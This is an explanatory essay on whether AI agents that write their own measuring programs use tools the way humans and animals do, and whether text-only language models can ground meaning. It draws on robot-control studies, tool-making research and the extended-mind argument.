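# Whether AI systems use tools as humans do, and whether a language model without senses can understand

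## What tools, instruments, senses and grounding are

AI systems built on language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) now write some of their own programs for seeing and measuring. In *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026), one such system controlled a simulated robot that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The system wrote a short program that took distance readings from an overhead camera, picked out whatever was at the right height, and located the nut and the pegs.

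Cases like this raise two questions. The first is whether an AI system that builds an instrument extends a cognitive capacity as a person does with a stick, a microscope or a notebook. "Extend" is meant here in the strong sense of the extended cognition thesis, which holds that the notebook can be part of the thinking and not only an aid to it. The second question is whether learning mostly from text, without built-in senses, limits what a language model's words can mean and what it can understand.

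Whether AI systems use tools as humans do and whether a language model without senses can understand are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A system might make and use instruments much as humans do without grasping what its measurements are about. Research on animals gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey, 2025) cites a test of woodpecker finches, only some of which use tools in the wild. The tool users did no better than the others on problems about physical objects, and did better on only one test of general learning. Other studies do link tool use to higher abilities, so the finches show only that the two don't always go together. The classic example of understanding without tools comes from theology. Aquinas held that angels think without any capacity to sense, as Chalmers (2024) notes in *Does Thought Require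 Sensory Grounding?*

### How a language model uses a tool

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model runs, software turns the text into a sequence of whole numbers, each giving a token's place in a fixed vocabulary, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent. The model then estimates a probability for every token that might come next. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) writes this as P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token number t given all the tokens before it. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

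Nothing in that procedure can read a thermometer or move an arm. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, connects it to tools. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide from the maker of the Claude models, uses a question about the weather in San Francisco as its example. The developer first tells the model the tool's name, what it does and what information it needs. The model produces tokens that spell out a request, with the tool's name, the city and the temperature scale, and then stops. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness reads the request, looks up the weather and gets back "15 degrees". It adds those words to the text so far and runs the model on the longer text to produce an answer for the user.

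An agent is this arrangement in a loop. The harness carries out each request and adds the result to the text until the model produces a final message instead of another request. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls before it stops, and that the growing text can fill the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once.

A model using a ready-made tool gets the tool's description and result, but not the code that produces the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats code execution as a special case of tool use in which the tool is a code interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The model's request is then itself a program, so the model isn't limited to tools a developer chose in advance. This is how the robot-controlling agent could have an instrument that nobody had prepared for it.

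Models did not always use tools well. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers changed their methods. Around 2022 and 2023, they relied on instructions alone to get already trained models to use tools, often in a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. Then they trained models on examples of successful calls, and since 2024 they have increasingly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for calls that lead to good outcomes. Some of the skill therefore now comes from something like practice, which matters for any comparison with people, who also have to learn to use their tools.

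The harness can return only the kinds of input that the model accepts. A text-only model is trained on text and accepts nothing else, so a program must turn a camera's picture into words or numbers before the model can use it. A multimodal model also accepts images, sound or other signals, so the harness can give it the picture itself. The agent with the nut looked at the overhead image and also read the coordinates that its program printed. It is a good example for the question about tools but a poor one for the question about models without senses, because it took in images directly.

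### What counts as using a tool

Since the 1960s, biologists have tried to define tool use in a way that covers users very unlike humans. The most influential definition comes from Benjamin Beck's 1980 book *Animal Tool Behavior*, which St. Amant and Horton (2007) discuss in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*. Beck defines tool use as the "external employment of an unattached environmental object" to change more efficiently the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or the animal itself. The animal must hold or carry the tool during or just before use, and must be responsible for orienting it properly.

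Shumaker, Walkup and Beck revised this definition in 2011. Their version, which *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* gives in full, also allows the tool to be an attached object if the animal can manipulate it, and requires the animal to handle the tool directly. Dani and Ramsey spell out the underlying three-part relation, in which a user acts on a target with a tool. A climber who grips a knob of rock is not using a tool, because there is only the climber and the rock.

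Measuring fits this badly. Field researchers once saw a gorilla test the depth of a pool with a stick as it waded. The stick changed nothing about the water. One could say that it changed the "condition" of the gorilla, which now knew the depth, but St. Amant and Horton object that a word that elastic would make a tool of a hat on a chimpanzee's head. They propose a definition with two branches. Tool use is control over an external object that the user can freely manipulate, with the goal either of altering a target by a dynamic mechanical interaction or of "mediating the flow of information" between the user and its surroundings or other organisms. The second branch lets in the gorilla's stick, and instruments generally. (Shumaker, Walkup and Beck had considered a sentence to the effect that an animal's condition may include its sensory input or its knowledge. They left it out.)

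Tool making is separate from tool use. For St. Amant and Horton, it means shaping or modifying objects to serve better as tools, in preparation for using them. By that standard, an agent makes a tool when it writes a measuring program and uses that tool when the program runs.

All of these definitions are hard to apply to software. A language model holds nothing, so Beck's version excludes it. It is also unclear what "external" means when the model is itself a program, perhaps on the same machine as the tool. Alcock, whose 1972 definition Beck refined, ruled out anything "internally manufactured", which arguably includes a program that a model generates token by token. The 2011 revision is broader and allows things an animal's body produces, such as its dung. A calculator has no obvious target, since it neither alters an object nor brings in information from outside. It is also unclear who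 the user is, because the model writes the command and the harness carries it out. The harness is part of the surroundings if the user is the model alone, but closer to a hand if the user is the model and harness together.

Computer scientists have avoided this problem by writing their own definition. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the language model. The model uses the tool by generating the call and its inputs. The paper sorts tools by whether they perceive, act or compute, and a tool can do more than one of these. This is a sensible way to organise a field of engineering, but it can't be used to decide whether agents use tools as humans do, because it makes them tool users by stipulation.

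Fragaszy and Mangalam's concept of "tooling" (2018), by contrast, excludes a model with no body by definition. Tooling starts when an animal grasps an object and so turns its body into a "body-plus-object system" that acts mechanically on a target. The concept also excludes thrown stones and the gorilla with its stick, since the gorilla was not trying to affect the pool. Dani and Ramsey, who examine the concept at length, would keep tooling as one of four kinds of tool use, distinguished by whether the user holds the tool or lets it go, and whether the tool works mechanically or by changing the flow of information.

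Loosening the definition until everything fits doesn't help either. *Robot tool use* points out that if tool use is any use of surrounding objects towards a goal, a robot standing on the floor is using the floor as a tool. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use* sympathetically quotes Beck's admission that, after 15 years of trying to define the term, he had not been "totally successful". The definitions won't decide whether AI systems use tools as humans do, but they are still useful because they pick out control, a goal, a target and a flow of information.

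### Sensors, processing and senses

An instrument has a sensor and a processing part. The sensor is a physical device that turns something in the world, such as light or force, into a signal. The processing part turns that signal into something the user can take in. In an ordinary thermometer, the liquid is the sensor because it expands with heat, and the printed scale does the processing.

When an agent writes a perception program, it supplies only the processing. Code can sharpen a signal, combine it with others or extract a measurement from it, but it cannot produce a force reading if the robot has no force sensor or its software does not expose the reading. Earlier agents failed at the nut task almost every time. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the ready-made commands those agents used, which did not provide the sensing the task required.

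The gorilla's stick transmits the push of the river bed to the gorilla's hand, so it needs no sensor of its own. Many simple human tools also rely on a sense the user already has. A language model has no hand to feel with, so its instruments need a sensor that somebody else built, and their output has to reach the model as tokens or as an image. Whether this gives the model a sense depends on what a sense is.

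Chalmers distinguishes three features of the senses. They bring in input from the outside world. They involve a certain kind of rich experience, such as what it is like to see red. They also use analog or iconic representation, which is roughly picture-like rather than a string of discrete symbols. Seeing a tree normally involves all three, but each can be missing. Visual imagery needs no outside input, unconscious perception comes without experience, and a digital sensory system need not represent anything in a picture-like way.

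Whether text counts as a sense depends on the definition. If receiving input is enough, every language model has a sense. If a sense requires experience or picture-like representation, a text-only model arguably has none. Chalmers treats any one of these three as sufficient. This deliberately favors his opponents, because he aims in the address to show that a being could think without any senses, and a broad definition of sensing makes that harder to show.

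Giving a language model a camera changes less than one might expect. A text-only model already receives input, and it is doubtful that a multimodal model receives images in a picture-like format, because image files are normally digital. Chalmers calls it "far from obvious" that multimodal models have any experience. A measuring program is even less like ordinary sight, because it may return only a pair of numbers.

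### What "differ in kind" could mean

The claim that AI tool use differs in kind from human tool use could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Human and AI tool use could differ in mechanism, meaning what happens inside the user. St. Amant and Horton cite studies of macaques that found signs that the brain includes a tool in its representation of the body. When a language model uses a tool, it receives more tokens. Some difference in mechanism is certain because brains and neural networks are built differently, so pointing one out is interesting only if there is a reason why that particular mechanism matters.

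A difference of function is a difference in what the tool does for its user. The gorilla tests the water to learn where to step, and the agent measures the nut before moving the gripper. Described this way, the two look alike. To show a difference, one would have to find something that people do with their instruments and agents don't, such as noticing that a reading must be wrong or applying a skill to the next job. Experiments can test this claim more directly than the other three.

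A person who knows a tool well can feel as if their body extends to its far end. The philosopher Andy Clark calls such tools "transparent equipment". Language models may have no such experience. It is hard to test for even in animals, because they cannot report what they feel.

An AI agent may not be a user of tools at all. A thermostat contains a thermometer, but few people would say that it uses one. If an agent is like that, then the model and its program are just a larger tool in human hands, however closely their mechanism and function match those of human tool use. The question is whether the agent has goals, which biologists' definitions of tool use already rely on. St. Amant and Horton compare a wasp that pounds the ground with a pebble to flatten the earth around its nest to a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on the ground to open it. The movements are much the same, and only the animals'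 goals make the pebble a tool and the nut a target.

### Grounding and embodiment

Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing in the world it is about. The term comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how the symbols in an AI system come to mean anything. He answered that they need a causal connection to the world through the senses. On that view, as Chalmers reports it, "RED" must be grounded in seeing red. The definition itself doesn't require the senses, so the connection could also run through other speakers or through instruments.

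Embodiment is having a body that senses and acts. According to Dove (2021), in *Embodied Cognition*, embodied views share the idea that the body, or its interactions with its surroundings, constitutes or contributes to cognition in ways that the older picture of the mind as a computer cannot accommodate. Writers divide these views into "weak" and "strong" versions, but they use these words for two different contrasts.

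Chalmers distinguishes a weak thesis, that bodily processes partly constitute some thinking, from a strong thesis, that they partly constitute all thinking. Only the strong thesis would rule out thought in a system without a body.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes weak from strong embodiment by where the cognitive process takes place. Cognition is weakly embodied if it consists partly in brain activity typical of sensing and moving, as when the word "kick" activates the brain area for the foot. It is strongly embodied if it consists partly in features of the body beyond the brain, such as posture, movement or the position of the eyes. A bodiless network that learned from video and robot movements might, at a stretch, have something comparable to weak embodiment in this second sense, but it could not have strong embodiment.

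## How AI agents build their own instruments for perception

The agent with the nut and the pegs comes from OpenRUA, a large study that Chu and colleagues published in October 2026. They asked whether a coding agent can control a robot through its ordinary software or needs a special set of commands that engineers prepare in advance. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Claude Opus 5 model and gave it a terminal for typing commands on the robot's computer. Through the terminal, the agent could use ROS 2, the standard software for reading a robot's sensors and sending it motion commands. It also had a folder with some documentation and six short starter programs, including one that saved a camera image to a file. In the prompt, the researchers named the task and told the agent to survey the machine, do the task and check the result, but they didn't specify how to look at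 anything.

All of the robots were simulated. On CaP-Bench, a set of seven tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping up a spill, the agent succeeded in 99.0% of 700 attempts. Programs that human experts wrote for the same tasks reached 82.6%. On LIBERO-PRO, which moves the objects or changes the instructions of an older benchmark to detect robots that have only memorized it, the agent succeeded in 87.0% of 800 attempts. It did much worse on the 50 kitchen tasks of RoboCasa365, with a success rate of 39.4%, compared with 51.1% for a robot model trained on demonstrations of those same tasks.

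Chu and colleagues then examined how the agent had perceived its surroundings in the 1,500 attempts on CaP-Bench and LIBERO-PRO. In 96.80% of them, it ran its own measuring program, which combined depth readings or similar data with the geometry of the camera. In 72.67%, it processed a camera image with its own code and then looked at the result. Usually it had cropped or enlarged part of the image, and sometimes it had drawn a numbered grid over it. In 50.13%, it ran a program with a feedback loop, which read a sensor during a movement and used the reading to adjust or stop the movement. One such program pulled a drawer open in short bursts and stopped if the gap between the gripper's fingers fell below 8 mm, which would mean that the handle had slipped out.

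The study calls this behavior spontaneous, which slightly overstates it, because the agent had a worked example to build on. The documentation explained that a pixel and its depth together give a point in space, and one of the starter programs did that calculation for a single pixel. The agent ran that program in 29% of CaP-Bench attempts and 75% of LIBERO-PRO attempts, and in some others it read the code without running it. Using the supplied program alone did not count towards the 96.80%, so the agent did write measuring code nearly every time.

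Across the three benchmarks, 90–94% of the commands that sent the gripper to a particular position used coordinates that the agent's code had computed, so the agent did use its measurements to steer the arm. Chu and colleagues did not test the agent without such programs, however, so the percentages do not show that it needed them.

### From a depth reading to a position

A depth camera records the distance to the visible surface at each pixel. In the nut task, the camera looked straight down from 2.0 m above the floor and produced an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, which contains 307,200 distances. Written out as text, these would take at least hundreds of thousands of tokens, far too many for the model to read each time it needed to locate the nut. The agent's program reduced them to a few lines of coordinates.

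The program first calculated the height of the surface at each pixel by subtracting the pixel's depth from 2.0 m, so a depth of 1.1 m meant a height of 0.9 m above the floor. It kept only the pixels with heights between 0.825 m and 1.3 m, which picked out the nut and the pegs. It then joined neighboring pixels into patches and dropped any patch of fewer than 50 pixels.

The last step turned pixels into positions. Take a pixel at row 300 and column 400. The center of the image is at row 240 and column 320, so this pixel is 60 rows and 80 columns away from it. Those numbers aren't yet distances, because an object twice as far from the camera covers half as many pixels in each direction. The program treated the camera as a pinhole, with all the light passing through one point. The triangle inside the camera then has the same shape as the triangle outside it, which gives:

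distance from the camera's axis / depth = pixels from the center / focal length

The focal length, measured in pixels, was 579.4 for this camera. Rearranging the equation gives the two positions:

x = (300 − 240) × 1.1 / 579.4 ≈ 0.114 m

y = (400 − 320) × 1.1 / 579.4 ≈ 0.152 m

The point is therefore 0.9 m above the floor, and 11.4 cm along one axis and 15.2 cm along the other from the spot directly beneath the camera. At that depth, one pixel spans about 1.9 mm. The program repeated this calculation for every pixel in a patch and printed the patch's extent and average position.

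This short version works only because the camera points straight down. Before moving the arm, the agent repeated the measurement with a second camera that viewed the table at an angle. That calculation also needs a rotation to account for the camera's tilt and a shift to account for its location. The agent then compared the two sets of coordinates. It had also estimated the width of the nut's handle at 30.4 mm, and after closing the gripper it read the gap between the fingers as 30.35 mm.

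Comparing readings in this way is a large part of how people use instruments, so it is evidence that the agents' instruments serve a similar function. But the agents wrote code to check one camera against another in only 33% of the CaP-Bench attempts and 16% of the LIBERO-PRO attempts.

### Did force readings solve the nut task?

The agent put the nut on the peg in all 100 attempts. Three earlier agent systems, CaP-X, RHO and ASPIRE, had succeeded in 0%, 1% and 9% of attempts, even though each had built up programs or skills beforehand. Chu and colleagues attribute the low rates to missing sensing, because the commands those systems used could not read force. ROS 2 provided force readings from the robot's wrist, and the agent wrote a program that lowered the nut in seven short stages and took a reading after each.

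This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Chu and colleagues copied the earlier scores from published papers, and those systems ran on other models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The human experts' programs used the same restricted kind of command and still succeeded at the nut task 80% of the time, so force readings can't be strictly necessary. The readings also changed nothing in the one insertion that the study describes in detail. The program recorded no sideways force on the way down, and its automatic stops depended on the arm's planned path. A better model with accurate positions might have done as well without touch. Running Opus 5 again with the force readings switched off would help settle this.

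Force clearly did guide the robot in another task, restacking blocks. The agent's program lowered the gripper 2 mm at a time and stopped once the force had changed by more than 1.5 newtons, a rule no person had written for it.

### Why attempts failed

Chu and colleagues also read through 413 failed attempts from all three benchmarks and assigned each of them one main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Attempts |
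|---|---|
| The benchmark required something that the instruction did not state | 79 |
| The scoring rule contradicted the instruction | 19 |
| The agent ran out of time or turns while coping with undocumented behavior, such as doors that closed themselves | 140 |
| The object or the force needed was beyond the robot's limits | 75 |
| The agent made an error of control | 46 |
| The agent made an error of perception | 27 |
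| The agent wasted its budget waiting, or stopped too early | 27 |

Errors of perception account for only 27 of the 413 failures, or about 7%. Many of these happened because the agent didn't look, not because it measured badly. In one attempt, the agent was told to put alphabet soup and cream cheese in a basket. It mistook a can of tomatoes for the soup, put it in the basket, checked that both objects were there and reported success. It never inspected the blue soup can behind the milk.

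The count of 27 probably understates the problem, because an agent can measure correctly and then misuse the result. In one task, where one robot arm hands a hammer to the other, the agent measured the handle at 30 mm but told the receiving gripper to close to about half that width. When the first arm let go, the hammer shot out and fell to the floor. Chu and colleagues reasonably count this as a control error, but using a measuring instrument well also includes acting correctly on its reading.

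### Outside the simulator

In OpenRUA, people had supplied the sensors and documented how to read them. The simulation also made the work easier. Its clock stopped while the model was reasoning, so nothing moved in the meantime, and its sensors lacked the noise, gaps and calibration errors of real ones. Each attempt started with a new folder, so the agent lost its instruments after every job and had to rebuild them for the next.

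Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, removed some of these limits by connecting coding agents to real two-armed robots. The agents first had to write a program to detect from sensor data whether an attempt at a task had worked, using a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and feedback from people. The program for pushing a pin into a hole combined the visual alignment of the parts, the height of the robot's hand and an estimate of force. The program for threading a zip tie checked two camera views to avoid false positives and returned a result in under 150 milliseconds. The agents then used these programs as a fixed measure of success while they improved the robot's control code by trial and error.

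AI agents reached 99% success on several delicate tasks in CaP-Bench, with up to eight tries allowed in each attempt. Three different agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in a simulator, but two of them failed on a real table, so the CaP-Bench result may not carry over to a physical robot.

After the pin task in Xiao and colleagues' study, the agents wrote down what they had learned. A new round of agents received these notes before learning to seat a graphics chip in its socket, and they reached a high success rate. This is at least roughly like a person taking a skill from one job to the next, although the agents passed on the knowledge through a document rather than through a change in the model.

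### How models came to make tools

Language models gradually took over building instruments. In VisProg, which Tanmay Gupta and Aniruddha Kembhavi introduced in 2022, a language model answered questions about a picture by writing short programs that called ready-made vision tools, such as an object detector. ViperGPT did much the same with Python code in 2023. The model chose the tools and their order, but people had built every component that processed the image. In *Code as Policies* (2023), a language model controlled robots in a similar way, writing programs from perception and movement commands that engineers had provided.

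Work on tool making began in 2023 with *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM). In LATM, GPT-4 wrote a reusable tool from a few worked examples, and a weaker model could then use that tool, according to *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Later systems added libraries of tools and ways of checking them.

In 2025, OpenAI introduced models that could "think with images". *Vision-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes this approach as an agent using its own vision to inspect a picture, either directly or after simple operations such as cropping and zooming. The agent in OpenRUA did this too, and it also took measurements with code it wrote for the scene in front of it.

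### Training a model to make tools it can use

LATM and most of its successors prompted an existing model to write tools without training it to do so. Tam and colleagues object that the model therefore never learned whether anyone could use the tools it wrote. In August 2026, they addressed this with SMITH, which uses reinforcement learning to train a single model to both make and use tools.

In a building task, the model sees four questions with their answers. It has to write a Python function that solves problems of that type, together with a short description of the function's name and inputs. A second copy of the model then tries to answer 16 harder questions with the tool. It sees the description but not the code. The main part of the reward is the share it gets right:

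reward = correct answers obtained by calling the tool / 16

Correct answers that the copy reaches without the tool receive no reward, so a model can't make up for a useless tool by reasoning well. In a tool-use task, the model gets a question and descriptions of three tools, only one of which is relevant. It receives a higher reward if it finds the right answer in fewer steps.

Tam and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters, which then scored 79.9% on ten kinds of puzzle it had not practiced. Without the training, the same model scored 58.3% using the LATM method, and an untrained model with 30 billion parameters scored 74.1%. The gain over the best alternative was modest, since the untrained small model scored 76.5% with CRAFT, a more elaborate prompting system.

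Training on both jobs was not enough by itself. When the copy that tested the tools stayed fixed, the model scored 66.9%, slightly less than a version trained only on tool making. The score rose to 78.3% when Tam and colleagues regularly updated the testing copy from the model in training. The benefit seems to come from testing the tools with a copy that is also improving.

The puzzles were exact problems in arithmetic, algebra and logic, which are very different from a task like measuring a nut. The results still show that tool making can improve with practice, as tool use can. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 76.6% across all the tests with the small model's tools and 70.2% with its own, so the tools were not especially suited to the model that made them.

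### Could a text-only model work from raw sensor data?

The agent in OpenRUA could look at images, so a stronger test of perception through code alone would give raw sensor readings to a model trained only on text and require it to write the processing code itself. Several studies meet some of these conditions.

Tam and colleagues tested their small text-only model on questions about photographs it never saw. The model wrote a program that called three supplied functions, which located objects, cropped the picture and answered simple questions about it. The program gave the right answer 42.6% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the untrained model using the LATM method. But one of the supplied functions was itself a vision model that answered questions in words, so the text-only model was mostly deciding what to ask. *Vision-as-a-Tool* took this approach further by letting GLM-5.2, working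 as a text-only coding agent, call an outside multimodal model to examine pictures while it turned them into web pages, drawings and 3D models. The results were competitive with those of GPT-5.5, which can process images itself.

Some agents that can view images directly still do much of their visual work through code. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) examined 1,500 records of three commercial agents solving visual problems by writing programs. OpenAI's Codex usually relied on looking at the image. Claude Code averaged 2.8 views of the image and 3.3 checks of its pixel values per task. Google's Gemini CLI rarely opened the image and instead reconstructed the scene with scripts that read pixel values across it. This comes close to perceiving an image through calculation alone, but Gemini and Codex are both multimodal, and what they learned from images may well help them guess what a block of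 brown pixels is likely to be.

A model could also read the sensor's numbers directly, without a program. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration in E-Textile Design* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which language models used their general knowledge to interpret data from networked devices. This is difficult because of the volume of data. According to *SensorLM* (2025), continuous data from wearable devices either overwhelms standard language-model methods or has to lose the detail needed to match it to events. *SensorLM* instead trained new models on sensor data paired with descriptions, using over 59 million hours of recordings from more than 103,000 people. Because these models take sensor data as a new kind of input, their results don't show what a text-only model can do.

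None of these cases involves a model that was trained only on text and wrote its own code to process raw readings. No obvious technical barrier prevents this. A model doesn't need sight to run the depth program, and the pinhole formula is in textbooks. Identifying which patch is the nut would be harder. The agent in OpenRUA had already recognized the parts in the overhead picture, but a text-only model would have to identify them from a list of shapes and sizes.

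### Can an agent design the sensor itself?

An agent that designed a new sensor would do more than OpenRUA's agent, which received the sensing half of its instrument ready-made. In some work, AI only directs or arranges existing sensors. *A Comprehensive Review of Large Language Models for Nanophotonics* (2026) describes a system that takes a request such as "check Alice's breathing", splits it into steps and writes Python code to run electromagnetic hardware that people built. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration in E-Textile Design* cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT suggested where on the body to put motion sensors, and its suggestions gave comparable accuracy with fewer sensors.

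*Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (2026) comes closer to AI agents building their own instruments. In it, language models proposed valid, physically sensible layouts for particle detectors, but reinforcement learning produced the strongest designs.

In the most complete example, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt to Prototype*, asked Claude Fable 5, working inside Claude Code, to design an antenna for satellite navigation. An antenna is a sensor because it turns radio waves into an electrical signal. This one included an amplifier on the same circuit board. The agent wrote scripts to operate three professional design programs and produced a full set of manufacturing files in about two hours.

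An experienced engineer would know which material to use for the antenna's board, but the agent simulated two. The antenna's radiation efficiency was 28% with the standard material and 78% with a high-frequency laminate, so the agent chose the laminate. Later, one measure of how well the antenna handles circularly polarized waves (the kind it had to receive) seemed stuck at 3 dB, the worst value the specification allowed. The agent ran a separate simulation to rule out the feed line, then found that the limit came from its own search and not from the antenna. It had changed one dimension at a time and sampled the frequencies too coarsely. Changing two dimensions together brought the figure down to 2.46 dB.

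All of those figures come from simulation, because nobody had built the board when Heinrichs and colleagues wrote their paper. The human engineer also wrote the specification, chose the transistor, asked for an extra filter halfway through and spotted places where the simulation did not match the layout. Heinrichs and colleagues conclude that checking a design through physical measurement is "inherently beyond the scope of an LLM agent". That looks too strong, given that the agents in Xiao and colleagues' laboratory were already taking measurements on real robots.

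A more important limit is that the antenna met a need that an engineer had specified, and the agent had no use for it. The agent did not come across something it could not detect and then set out to build a device to detect it.

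## The view that AI tool use extends cognition as human tool use does

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some of a person's thinking can take place outside the head. They wrote about people, but little in their argument requires the thinker to be human.

Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which shapes fall down the screen and the player turns them to fit the gaps below. A player can imagine a shape turning, or press a button that turns it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that a quarter turn on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, because it changes the world to make a problem easier to solve.

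Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They expect us to accept the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button and screen do the same work, so the only obvious difference is that they are outside the skull. Whether that difference matters is the point in dispute. This reasoning relies on the parity principle: if a process would count as part of thinking if it happened in the head, it also counts when it happens outside the head.

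The other example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They consider it needlessly complicated to say instead that Otto only believed the address was in the notebook, because explanations of almost everything he does would then have to mention the notebook.

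Not every notebook would qualify. Otto rarely acts without consulting his when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this earlier acceptance is necessary, because people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

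### Tools that work differently from the brain

Otto's notebook doesn't work much like a memory. Its entries are separate and stay as he wrote them, whereas memories in the brain may blend and interfere with one another. In *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, Sutton treats this as a serious problem for anyone who relies on parity alone. Clark answers that an entry only has to be available to guide Otto's behavior as a memory would, even if the two work differently.

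Sutton prefers to argue for the same thesis from complementarity. The outside part of a thinking system need not copy anything in the brain, and can be useful because it differs. Writing, for example, lasts longer than memory and passes easily from one person to another. Richard Menary defends a related view, that thinking consists partly in what people do with their bodies when they use things like written symbols. His version is therefore harder to apply to a system without a body.

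Complementarity describes the agent with the nut and the pegs better than parity does. The model could recognize a nut in a picture but couldn't practically read all the depth camera's distances, which the program handled easily without identifying a nut. But almost every useful tool does something its user can't do unaided, so complementarity alone can't distinguish tools that are part of thinking from those that merely help. Sutton claims only that tools become part of the mind in certain circumstances, and identifying those circumstances still requires something like the conditions on Otto's notebook.

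### Do an agent's programs and notes meet the conditions?

Applying the conditions does not require first deciding whether a language model thinks. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, suggest that readers who dislike calling a model "cognitive" can call it computational and ask whether the outside resource is part of an extended computation. A positive answer would then be a weaker claim, but the argument would be much the same.

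An agent's measuring program is most like the Tetris button, because it carries out a process, while the agent's stored notes are more like Otto's notebook. The four conditions were meant for stored beliefs, so they fit the notes better, but they are still informative about the program.

**Constant presence.** The agent in OpenRUA rarely acted without a measuring program it had written, but it had to write its programs again for every attempt. Otto would be in a similar position if he lost his notebook every evening. This may not matter for a process, since Clark and Chalmers allow that a module plugged into the brain for one task would be part of thinking while it was plugged in. Notes meet the condition if the harness adds them to the model's text at the start of every job, but not if they sit in a file that the model may or may not open.

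The program clearly meets the condition of **easy access**, because its result reaches the model as a few lines of text, and the model has no easier way to receive information. Notes already in the context window are just as accessible. A large folder of old notes is less accessible, because the model has to find the right one.

The agent in OpenRUA usually acted on its measurements without writing code to cross-check them. This automatic trust counts in favor of extension, but using an instrument well includes checking it, so an agent that doubted every reading would measure better while being a weaker case of an extended mind. The conflict is milder than it looks, because people sometimes check their memories too, and Clark requires only that the user trust the resource about as much as a clear memory.

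**Earlier acceptance.** An agent can't have accepted a measurement before taking it, but this hardly counts against the program, because a fresh measurement isn't a stored belief. Notes come closer to meeting this condition because an agent wrote them, although calling this conscious acceptance would assume a great deal. In Xiao and colleagues' robot experiments, one round of agents wrote notes and a later round used them. If each run is a separate agent, the later agents were reading notes that other agents had written.

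Notes that are always loaded are therefore quite similar to Otto's notebook. The parity principle also gives good reason to count the measuring program as part of the model's cognition, provided the model's own processing is the kind of thing that can be extended.

### Digital Andy

Smart, Clark and colleagues tried out the idea on Digital Andy, a system they had built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. It consists of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the information the model receives from a store of 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words.

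The builders cut the publications into passages and used another model to turn each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone asks a question, an app converts it into numbers in the same way and finds the closest passages. The app then sends GPT-3.5 a prompt containing the question, these passages and an instruction to use the passages. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, leaves GPT-3.5's parameters unchanged.

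The researchers asked the model 20 questions with and without the store. Without it, and with an ordinary prompt, the model could not correctly answer a question about Clark's term "wideware", and it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. It answered both correctly with the store, but also without it when the researchers told it to impersonate Clark.

The model had evidently learned some of Clark's philosophy in training, whereas Otto presumably has no memory of the museum's address. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem, and they don't think it is fatal. Someone who works out 777 × 999 on paper may also be able to do it in their head, but that doesn't change the role of the paper when they use it. Likewise, what the model learned in training doesn't change the role of the retrieved passages if it uses them, and there is good evidence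 that it did, at least sometimes. In another test, the system could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the app had retrieved a paragraph that mentioned the cat.

Digital Andy fails as an example of extended cognition because of the agency problem. Otto decides to open his notebook, but GPT-3.5 doesn't decide to search the store; the app runs the search and gives it the result. The app also receives the user's question at the start and the model's answer at the end, so one could just as well say that the model extends the app.

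Smart and colleagues consider a version of the story in which a man called George looks things up for Otto. They put the case to Digital Andy, which answered that Otto's mind could still be extended, but this answer does not satisfy them. In their view, George might count as part of Otto's extended thinking if he acted on Otto's request or kept track of what Otto needed to know, but the app does neither for the model. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended AI system, though they admit that the matter is not clear-cut and that the three of them disagree about how much the agency problem matters.

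To qualify, a system should start the outside process itself and be affected by the result. Smart and colleagues mention "active" retrieval, in which a search begins only when the probabilities of the model's first answer suggest that the answer would be poor. They also mention agentic models, which can call on outside services without explicit instructions, and expect the agency problem not to apply to these models.

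The agents of 2026 largely support this. In OpenRUA, the model's own output contained the request for each measurement, and the result shaped the model's next step. The harness that ran the program played the role George plays when he acts on Otto's request. Redundancy is hardly a problem either, because the model could not have learned in training where this particular nut was. It might have estimated the position from the picture, but it mostly steered the arm by the computed coordinates. If the agency problem was Digital Andy's only flaw, an agent like this one is an extended system.

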